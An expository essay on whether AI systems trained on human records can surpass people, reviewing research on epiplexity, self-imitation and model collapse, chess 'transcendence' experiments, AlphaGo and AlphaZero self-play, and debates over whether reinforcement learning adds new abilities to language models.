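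The researchers tested this with random sequences drawn from eight symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depended only on the one before it. A program made up a table of these probabilities and used it to generate 512 symbols. The model saw the sequence and the table, but with the probabilities for some of the symbols missing. To predict well, it had to look up the probabilities it could see and estimate the others from the sequence so far. It learned to do both, although the program had only looked probabilities up, and its final error matched the theoretical value for combining the two methods. The estimated epiplexity was higher than when the table was fully visible or fully missing.

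In a harder version, the researchers applied rule 30 four times to 32 cells, hid some of the starting cells, and asked the model for the result. The model could learn the task, but the computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if it was in effect testing every possible combination of their values. With 20 hidden cells, there are about a million combinations.

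Even rearranging the data can change what a model learns. The researchers trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. The second format had higher epiplexity and is harder, because the model has to infer how the players reached the position. After further training, the models that had learned from the second format did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

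These cases are small and artificial, but they refute the general claim that a model can't learn more than its source contains. They don't show how much a model could learn from human writing in this way. The paper's general theorem is much weaker than its experimental results, guaranteeing only that, if certain codes are unbreakable, some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. At that minimum rate, making the data a thousand times longer would add only about ten units of epiplexity. The experimental values are estimates from training runs. The simpler of the two estimation methods usually gives figures several times higher than the more rigorous one, though both tend to rank datasets similarly. Epiplexity also counts all structure, whether or not it helps with a particular task.

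### A model that learns only from itself

In all these experiments, the data came from something other than the model. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider what happens when a model's own output is the only source. Let Q be the probabilities that the present model gives to possible outputs, and R those of a successor trained to predict samples from Q. The successor's average penalty is

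E[−log R(X)] = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where X is an output drawn from the present model. H(Q) is the entropy of the present model's output, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far R's probabilities are from Q's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

Suppose the present model answers a certain yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and a successor is trained on its answers. An exact copy would have an average penalty of about 0.61, using natural logarithms. A successor that gave the right answer 90 per cent of the time would have a penalty of about 0.76, so training would push it back towards 70 per cent. If the samples are limited, the successor will differ somewhat from an exact copy, but only by chance, and it will tend to lose variety, a form of what researchers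 call model collapse.

Zenil and colleagues conclude that a model needs an independent criterion, or verifier, to tell an improvement from a mere change. The criterion could be the measured speed of a program or the result of an experiment. It doesn't have to come from people, and the share of human-written training material can fall almost to zero. They rule out a loop in which the same model proposes the changes, provides the training target and judges the result, because a rising score might then mean only that the model agrees with itself more.

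The latest version of the paper, revised since January 2026, calls its thesis "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem". It also rejects the idea that outside data must always make up some minimum share of the training material. Suppose outside data make up half the mixture in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on. After 99 rounds the share is only 1 per cent, but just a hundredth of the model's original error remains, and the error keeps shrinking towards zero. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half the original error remains for ever. The outcomes differ because the first series of shares adds up to infinity and the second doesn't.

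The paper also includes a small experiment in which a learner had to identify a hidden rule from the first eight digits of a binary sequence. After 14 rounds, learners that added their own predictions to the evidence predicted later digits with 54 per cent accuracy, little better than chance. Learners that received a true digit in each round reached 99 per cent, or 100 per cent if they could choose which digit to ask for. All the learners agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so agreement did not indicate progress.

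That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the successful learners were given new facts. Fourteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 16,384 possibilities, which is more than the 11,250 candidate rules. A proof checker's verdict, by contrast, follows from the axioms and the proposed proof, so by the classical measures it adds almost no information. A system can still use that verdict to decide which of its attempts to keep. An independent criterion can therefore guide training without supplying new facts about the world.

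### Where the two papers agree

Finzi and colleagues write that computation can create information, and Zenil and colleagues write that it can't, but they disagree mostly about what "information" means. Both papers accept the classical theorems and argue that these don't determine what a learner with limited resources can find out.

Zenil and his co-authors illustrate this with a row of digits containing a single 1. With 1,024 positions, the row contains 10 bits of information about where the 1 is. A learner who can inspect only half the positions gains 5.5 bits on average, and one who can inspect them all gains the full 10. Only the amount of accessible information differs, since the row is the same in both cases. Finzi and his co-authors would describe a similar gain from extra computation as new information for that learner.

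Their results about prediction don't conflict either. A model can learn more from an outside source than the source itself used, but a model that perfectly imitates itself stays the same. The chess experiment suggests a case in between, in which someone could train a successor on a model's own stories, arranged so that it has to work backwards from the endings. This might teach the successor to do something the first model couldn't. On Zenil and his co-authors' account, this would no longer be pure self-imitation, because whoever chose the new arrangement has changed the training objective.

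### Knowledge that is implicit in the record and knowledge that is absent

An answer is implicit in the human record if it could be worked out from the record with enough computation, and absent if the record is compatible with more than one answer. Neptune's place in Galileo's notebooks was implicit until 1980, when someone noticed it. Whether White can force a win from the starting position in chess is still implicit, because the rules determine it but nobody knows the answer. The wording of a burnt letter is absent if no copy, draft or description survives. The result of an experiment nobody has run is also absent if well-supported theories disagree about it.

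Some cases are hard to classify. The laws of physics in the record may determine the melting point of a compound that nobody has made, but calculating it could take far more work than making the compound and heating it. As computers improve, calculation can replace some of these measurements.

For a system confined to the record, the derivation claim holds for knowledge that is absent from the record but not for knowledge that is implicit in it. People face the same limit, since a physicist has to run an experiment to learn its result when existing knowledge doesn't settle it. An AI that can run experiments or read instruments has a second source of information, so the chain X → Y → Z no longer describes it.

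People know things they have never recorded, which gives them one advantage over a system that has only the record. A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, and a written recipe may not contain enough detail for anyone else to work it out. A model trained only on the record might never recover that knowledge, however long it computes.

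## How a model trained on human work can outperform each contributor

The comparison with evolution did not rule out a narrower version of the derivation claim, that a system trained only to imitate people cannot exceed them. A language model that has only been pretrained is such a system. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts the claim in a form that can be proved or refuted. The claim is true of a model that reproduces its sources exactly, but false after a small change in how the model's answers are chosen.

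"Transcendence" is their word for a trained model scoring higher than the best of the people whose output it was trained on. Let x be a question, such as a chess position, and y an answer, such as a move. Each of the k contributors is a rule f₁, ..., f_k that gives every answer a probability, and R(f) is the average score of someone who answers by rule f. The model transcends its sources if

R(model) > max R(f_i), taken over all contributors i.

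The right-hand side is one person's score. If three contributors score 50, 60 and 70, the model has to beat 70, regardless of how well the three might do as a team.

### Why an exact imitator cannot beat its best source

Suppose that every contributor is equally likely to have answered any given question, and that the model has unlimited data and can learn any pattern. It then minimises its prediction penalty by matching the average of the contributors:

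f̄(y|x) = (1/k) · Σ f_i(y|x)

Drawing an answer from this average is the same as picking a contributor at random and letting that person answer. Over many questions, the model's score is therefore the average of the contributors' scores, which can't be higher than the best contributor's score. With contributors at 50, 60 and 70, the model scores 60, and more data or a larger model would not raise that score.

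Sampling at random limits a model's accuracy. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 60 per cent, it will still answer wrongly 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature near zero, it picks the most probable answer almost every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that if always choosing the most probable answer beats the best contributor, then so does sampling at any temperature below some threshold.

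For example, suppose three chess players each find the good move half the time in a certain position. The rest of the time, each player always makes the same mistake, different from the other two players' mistakes. Averaging the three players' move probabilities gives the good move a probability of 1/2 and each mistake 1/6.

| Method | Right if the mistakes differ | Right if the mistake is the same |
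|---|---|---|
| Sample from the average | 50% | 50% |
| One vote among the three | 62.5% | 50% |
| Sample at temperature 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| Take the most probable move | 100% | 50% |

The good move wins the vote outright in the 50 per cent of cases where at least two of the three players propose it. In another 37.5 per cent, exactly one player proposes it and the vote is a three-way tie. Breaking the tie at random picks the good move a third of the time, which adds 12.5 points and brings the total to 62.5 per cent. Low temperature does better than this small Condorcet jury because the model has estimated each move's probability from many games, in effect polling the same players repeatedly.

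If all three players favour the same mistake, it is as probable as the good move, and neither a vote nor a low temperature helps. If they made it 55 per cent of the time, each player would be right 45 per cent of the time, but the low-temperature model would never be right, because lowering the temperature amplifies whatever the sources do most often. A language model trained on text that repeats a popular myth more often than its correction may therefore do worse than the minority of writers who knew better.

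A model can outperform a person even when it is trained only on that person's work, provided the person's errors are scattered. Suppose a player picks the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses at random among all 20 legal moves. The best move then has a probability of 43 per cent and every other move 3 per cent, so a model that takes the most probable move always picks the best one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes an older finding of this sort. Researchers had clinicians make many predictions and fitted a simple equation to each clinician's judgments, not to the real outcomes. The equation, which few people would call intelligent, predicted the outcomes better than the clinician did because it left out the noise in the clinician's judgments.

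### Chess models that outplayed the players they learned from

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with chess models of 50 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They selected training games from about a billion played on the website Lichess, limiting one model to games by players rated up to 1000, another to 1300 and another to 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95 per cent. They gave the models the games as text, without a board or the rules. They calculated each model's rating from 300 games against the Stockfish engine at three of its weaker levels, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

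At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At ordinary temperature, their advantage over those players disappeared, as the theory predicts. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players at any temperature.

Averaged across moves, the lower temperature raised the first model's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, only from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably for twenty moves and then giving away a queen. Different players blunder in different positions, so choosing the most probable move avoids most of the blunders.

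The researchers attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. For positions that occurred more than 100 times, they measured the entropy of the moves people chose, which is high when players choose many different moves. It was highest for players rated up to 1000 and lowest for those rated up to 1500. They say a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. Better players share more of their remaining mistakes, presumably because these come from things none of them understands.

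That explanation is plausible, but it rests on three datasets, and the entropy figures leave out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. A small model that isn't shown the board may also be unable to play much above 1500, whatever games it is trained on. Voting also can't explain how the models play in positions that occurred only once, where they must have applied what they learned from similar positions.

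### Picking the right expert and joining facts

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform its contributors. It calls averaging out errors skill denoising, and the other two skill selection and skill generalisation. To test them, the researchers built a large network of made-up facts, such as who holds which job and in which country, with invented names so that no model could have met them before. Simulated experts each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. The researchers trained language models on paragraphs that these experts "wrote", then asked the models to complete the true facts.

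In the denoising test, each expert got 20 per cent of the facts right, and the errors were random and independent. With 100 experts, the model got more than 80 per cent right at temperature zero but stayed near 20 per cent at temperature 1. The higher score was possible even though most experts were wrong about any given fact, because about 20 of them agreed on the truth while the other 80 were spread over many different falsehoods.

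Real people's errors are seldom so scattered, as Abreu and colleagues point out, because non-experts tend to share misconceptions. Selection can still work where voting fails, as long as people write more about the subjects they know.

Suppose a lawyer is right about 90 per cent of legal questions and 30 per cent of medical ones, and a doctor the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60 per cent. If each wrote half the texts in each field, a model that imitated those texts exactly would also score 60 per cent. If each wrote 80 per cent of the texts in their own field, the model would score 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent, beating both of them at ordinary temperature. The earlier proof doesn't apply here because it assumed that everyone is equally likely to have answered every question. If each wrote 80 per cent of the texts in the other's field instead, the model would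 score 42 per cent.

For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that an exact imitator can transcend only if

E[(r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is an expert's score on a question, g is the probability that this expert wrote the text about it, and E is the average over the test. In other words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to be the one who wrote about it. In their experiment each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, concentrated in a few areas. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own areas, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

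Selection alone gives a model breadth. In the example, the model beats the lawyer overall but is still worse at law, so it can satisfy the individual reading but not the best-expert reading. The chess models went further and beat every one of their sources at chess.

Generalisation can let a model answer questions that no single expert can. One expert may know where a composer was born and another which river runs through that town, while neither knows which river runs through the composer's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on the separate facts, along with 80,000 worked combinations, each known to at least one expert. The model learned the separate facts almost perfectly. On combinations that crossed from one expert's area into another's, it was right 34 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for crude guessing based on which names tend to occur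 together. Rewording the training paragraphs in several ways raised this to 37 per cent. Having the model write out the intermediate step (the town) raised it to over 60 per cent, because this splits the problem into two simple questions, each of which some expert can answer.

This small model was poor at combining facts in a single step but much better when it wrote out its reasoning. The experiment used simple facts about invented people, so the result may not apply to combining two theories in physics.

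*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes how a model could outperform even a single person who makes no errors. A baker might score any loaf accurately without being able to say which oven temperature and rising time would produce the best one. From thousands of these scores, a model could learn how temperature and rising time affect the score, and a program could then search for the combination with the highest predicted score. Recorded judgments can therefore convey knowledge that the baker could not have written as a recipe.

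### When predicting people requires outdoing them

The record also contains facts that people wrote down but could not predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI build an argument on this in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets night after night, but he did not find the laws behind their motion. Johannes Kepler used the records to discover that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity.

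Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained on everything written up to 1601 that has never heard of Brahe and has to predict each entry in his journal. Brahe could find the position of Mars by looking up, but the AI has to work it out beforehand, including on the nights when Mars seems to stop and move backwards. The laws of planetary motion were implicit in Brahe's record, and training strengthens whatever inside the AI makes its predictions more accurate, so it rewards astronomical insight that Brahe never had.

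Yudkowsky had already made the same general point as Sutskever's murder mystery in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a 2023 essay about OpenAI's GPT language models. If a web page gives the product of two primes and then the primes, its author only had to multiply, but the model has to factor the product to predict the primes. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a medical report that breaks off just before the patient's ammonia level. The next word could be "elevated" or "normal", depending on the patient's body and not on the doctor's prose.

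The essay similarly argues that an actress who knows you well enough to play your errors on stage is not necessarily as error-prone as you are. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. They selected over a million positions in which it blunders when set to imitate weak players but finds the best move when set to imitate strong ones. Then they trained simple classifiers to read 172 features of the position, such as threats to particular pieces, from the model's internal state. The classifiers were about 96 per cent accurate at every rating, so the model's internal state still contained the information needed for a better move when it played like a beginner.

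The researchers then retrained only the model's last layer, about 8 per cent of its parameters. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. This only partly supports the actress comparison, because the training moves were ones the model already chose when imitating its strongest players. The retraining recovered skill that the model had shown elsewhere and did not produce skill beyond that of its sources.

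Yudkowsky's essay ends with the bolder claim that "the task GPTs are being trained on is harder than being an actual human". Some commenters object that this compares a task with a level of performance. People also have tasks that nobody performs perfectly, and this has not made anyone superhuman. How far a system gets depends on its design and computing power. Defenders answer that Yudkowsky meant only that prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* makes roughly this more modest case.

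The modest version seems right, but it is little help in predicting what training will produce. The positions of Mars are a tiny part of everything written before 1601, and predicting them better would hardly reduce the average penalty. A model might never learn the law, or might find a simpler method that predicts Mars's positions equally well.

### Models that predicted orbits without Newton's laws

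In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to the Brahe example. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

To find out whether the model had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the rest. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A model that already worked with masses and distances should need few examples, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described the predictions, they got a different one for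 each of five samples, and none made sense. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search found the correct law every time they applied it to a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

Three general-purpose models of that year (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did mostly poorly in a smaller test. The researchers did not tell these models that the numbers were forces, and developers have since replaced all three. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves cite research on orbits as a sign that language models are "not quite there yet", though they add that AI has since begun to outperform mathematicians in some ways.

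The failure depended on details of the set-up. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. The model was not told which symbols were neighbours, such as 3,000 and 3,001, and never fully learned this, so it internally represented a circular orbit as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, it could not compute distances, let alone forces.

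Liu and colleagues gave their own models ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. A model given the previous 100 positions then learned Kepler's solution. The researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal state almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When they gave a model only the last two positions, the pattern reversed, and they could read the force with an R² of about 0.999. Two positions are enough to estimate a planet's velocity, which Newton's method needs, but too few to fit an ellipse directly.

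This weakens the Brahe argument without refuting it. The model with the longer view found the ellipses, which Brahe never did. But it also made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one, so training for accuracy alone did not push it towards gravity. People who already knew the answer had to restrict the model's view to get it to learn Newton's forces. A model trained on orbits alone is also a poor stand-in for one trained on a whole library, which might need a single theory to predict planets, tides and falling stones.

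### Each contributor, or all of them together

A model can therefore surpass each contributor through imitation alone, provided that the contributors make different errors or that their expertise shows in what they choose to write about. The chess models did this in one subject, and the simulated experts show how a model could do it across many.

A model that outperforms each contributor may still not surpass what they could work out together, because people can use the same methods. Abreu and colleagues introduce each of their three routes with a human example: a group that votes, a group that sends legal questions to its lawyer, and a lawyer and a cryptographer who reason through a case together. If the three chess players each looked at the position afresh ten times and counted all 30 proposals, they would choose the good move over 98 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues compared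 their models with individual players' ratings, not with a thousand weak players voting on every move.

Real groups rarely pool what they know so thoroughly. The crowd that lost to Kasparov could have played a drawing move but voted for another. A model that pools knowledge well might therefore beat many existing teams, but imitation doesn't guarantee that, and only a direct comparison can show whether it does.

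Even in the Brahe example, the AI does only what people can do together. An AI that had found Kepler's and Newton's laws in 1601 would have been ahead of every astronomer alive, but people starting from the same records found those laws within the century. Factoring the product of two very large primes would be a better candidate for a task beyond all of humanity, and Yudkowsky grants that GPT obviously won't succeed at it.

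Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert. Abreu and colleagues likewise leave "skill discovery" outside their framework. During pretraining, a model can learn which moves people played and how those games ended, but it can't try a move that nobody has played and see whether it wins.

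## Learning from games, proofs and experiments instead of human examples

A system can go beyond the moves in its training data if it practises as well as imitates. To practise, it proposes many answers, a verifier scores them, training makes the successful ones more probable, and the improved system starts again. Nobody has to supply a better answer, so the people who set the problems don't need to be able to solve them. Samuel's checkers program used an early form of this method.

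Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts. With 200 attempts at each problem, it will find at least one right answer to about 87 per cent of them, and the verifier can pick those answers out. If p(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y to a problem, the answers that pass the check have the probabilities

q(y) = p(y) · r(y) / P

where r(y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the model's total probability of being right. A successor that imitated q exactly would always be right on that problem. If every answer passed, q would equal p and the successor would be no better than the first model, as in the pure self-imitation that Zenil and colleagues analysed.

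The model improves less on new problems, because it has to carry over what it learned. But if its success rate on them rises from one in 100 to one in ten, it may also start solving harder problems, which it used to solve once in 10,000 attempts, often enough for the next round of training to use them.

### Why the checker can be weaker than the solver

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but a child can check the finished grid in a couple of minutes by looking for repeated digits. A proof checker applies fixed rules line by line, regardless of how anyone found the proof. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a route from weak to strong, in which a model's present ability to set and check tasks can help train it to solve tasks it can't yet solve.

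A problem can also be too hard for a model to learn from, even when a solution would be easy to check. If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a proof, a thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail, and training can't improve the model when every attempt scores zero. Training needs problems that the model sometimes solves, or a score that gives credit for partial progress. Two-player games meet this need almost automatically, because a model playing against a copy of itself wins about half the time.

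Verifiers also differ in whether they can add new information. A proof checker only helps a system find what already follows from recorded human knowledge, while an experiment can supply facts that nobody had recorded.

### AlphaGo and its successors

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150, so no computer can search all the continuations. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo began by imitating people. A neural network learned from 30 million positions on an online Go server to predict an expert's next move, and got 57 per cent of them right. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself. For every move a that it made in a position s, training changed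 its parameters in proportion to

z · ∇ log p(a|s)

where z is +1 if it went on to win and −1 if it lost, and ∇ log p(a|s) is the direction of change that makes the move more probable. A blunder in a game that it won anyway also became more probable, but over many games good moves turn up more often in wins. The practised copy beat the pure imitator in more than 80 per cent of their games.

Another network learned from the self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo combined these networks with a search that tries promising continuations. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, and in March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. For this one game, AlphaGo is a counterexample to the derivation claim in its individual sense, because it started from human games and surpassed the best human players.

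In the 2016 paper, the search worked better with the network trained only to imitate human moves than with the stronger network that had also practised through reinforcement learning. The researchers' explanation is that people choose among a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. This result anticipates a later dispute about language models.

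AlphaGo's successor used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started AlphaGo Zero from random play with only the rules. For each position, its network outputs a probability p(a) for every move and an estimate v of the result. A search guided by these numbers explores 1,600 simulated continuations and arrives at better move probabilities, π(a). When the game ends with result z, training reduces

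(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small penalty that keeps the parameters from growing too large. The first term is large when the network misjudged who would win, and the second when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The search acts as the teacher. It plays better than the network alone because it looks ahead, and once the network has learned to pick the same moves at a glance, the next search starts from a better position.

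Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied nearly the same method, which they called AlphaZero, to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

| Program | Human games used | Self-play training | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015) | 30 million positions | After imitation | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
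| AlphaGo Zero, first run | None | 4.9 million games in 3 days | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | None | 29 million games in 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | None | Passed Stockfish after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | None | Passed Elmo in under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |

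AlphaGo Master, the opponent in the third row, used human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Elmo was the champion shogi program. The chess match total comes from Chess.com's report, *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*. According to VentureBeat, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a later match of 1,000 games.

The most direct evidence about imitation comes from the AlphaGo Zero paper, where researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. That network remained better at predicting them than the self-taught one, but the self-taught one became the stronger player within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then shifted to variations that nobody had known. Beginners learn early about "ladders", long chases that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only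 late in its training.

The training times understate how much computation was needed. AlphaZero's four hours of chess training used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games, which is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip. Some of the skill also came from search rather than the trained network. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 without search, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and 5,185 with it. On that scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games.

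People still supplied the rules, the search method and the network's design, but the new corner sequences came from the practice games.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. At least in comparison with other programs, this is evidence against the objection that AlphaZero merely calculates faster and knows nothing that people don't. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) also found that many human chess concepts had formed inside the network, although it had never seen a human game.

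Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lacked. They searched AlphaZero's internal state for patterns that were stronger along the line of play it preferred than along lines it rejected. They then tried to teach each pattern to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero using example positions, and discarded the 97.6 per cent that didn't meet their standard. From the rest, they kept only patterns that AlphaZero's games accounted for better than human games did.

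Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. In one position, a grandmaster suggested moving a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move beside the black king, then retreated it to that square. Several moves later it gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved.

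The study was small and had no comparison group. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. Some of the gain may have come from players realising that they should look for strange moves. The study still makes it likely that AlphaZero had found ideas missing from centuries of recorded chess, and that the best human players could learn some of them from a few examples. People can therefore learn from what a machine discovers through practice, which raises the human standard that later machines have to beat.

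### Does reinforcement learning give language models new abilities?

Developers use the same loop on language models, with known answers to mathematics problems or automatic tests of code as the verifier. AlphaZero began with random moves, but a language model starts with what it learned from much of the human record. Reinforcement learning may therefore teach it something new, or may only make it more likely to use what it learned in pretraining.

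Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities with a measure called pass@k. A model makes k attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one of them is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves the first in 10 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second.

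| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | Nearly 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but it has lost a problem that the base model could solve.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also gave a high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest school-level problems that the models could solve, and found at least one valid solution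 for 24 of the 25 such problems that the base model solved.

Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did raise the whole curve. The researchers concluded that the methods then in use made a model's existing abilities more reliable but did not add new ones. They left open whether longer training or more interaction with an environment would change that.

Other groups soon reported exceptions. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the result depended on the model's size and the task. On problems from an American school competition, a 7-billion-parameter model overtook its trained version at high k, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but at 32 billion parameters the trained version stayed ahead at every k. On logic puzzles, which are probably rarer in pretraining data, training widened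 the range of problems that models of both sizes could solve.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a stronger exception. A small model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles from one artificial family, but solved all the puzzles after reinforcement learning in several stages. Given those 12,800 failures, its average success rate before the training was probably below one in 4,000. By the standard Yue and colleagues used, the model gained an ability, though its earlier success rate may not have been zero.

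By 2026, researchers had turned to asking when reinforcement learning adds abilities. According to a review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), it mostly makes a model better at selecting good answers on tasks where the base model already succeeds, but it may produce new behaviour on tasks near the edge of what the model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise attributes added abilities to a curriculum, an order of problems suited to what the model can already do.

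The review also reports a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning can't go beyond the base model because it never introduces tokens outside the base model's range. Strictly, no token is outside that range, because the formula that turns raw scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. The argument can only mean that some sequences are too rare to turn up in practice. Yue and colleagues grant that even random typing would solve every problem if k were astronomically large. Pass@k doesn't measure ability when k is that large.

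Training can also help a model produce new results by making it more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and the base model gets each right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95 per cent, the model will complete the proof 36 per cent of the time. It would almost certainly succeed within ten attempts, while the base model would almost certainly fail even with a thousand. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which real steps aren't, but long proofs and programs do depend on getting many ordinary steps right.

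The dispute matters less for the derivation claim than it seems, because Yue and colleagues compared trained models with base models, not with people. A base model can produce combinations of ideas that no single contributor had. If one in a thousand of these is correct and new, a verifier can identify it and training can make the model produce it often. AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics, so they are not limited to what people had already found, regardless of which stage of training made this possible.

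### Self-training without a reliable check

If nobody checks a model's output before training the next model on it, rare material tends to disappear. Suppose one text in 1,000 is about a particular small language, and a model writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is about that language, in which case the successor has nothing to learn it from. Each later generation can lose more rare material in the same way. After enough generations, this leads to model collapse, in which the models retain little but the most common patterns. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which enlarging the training set stopped helping when even a tiny share of it was generated text.

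Training on generated text doesn't always harm a model. *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation (Yang, 2026), describes a model that improved its own pretraining by writing extra training text based on a fixed collection of human documents, without help from a stronger model. This is compatible with the classical limits on information, because rearranging a source can make more of its content learnable.

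A model can also try to verify its own answers. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that when models criticise and rewrite their own answers, the gains level off after a few rounds. They also cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, in which models without outside feedback couldn't correct their own reasoning errors and often did worse after revising. One would expect this if the misunderstanding behind an error also affects the check.

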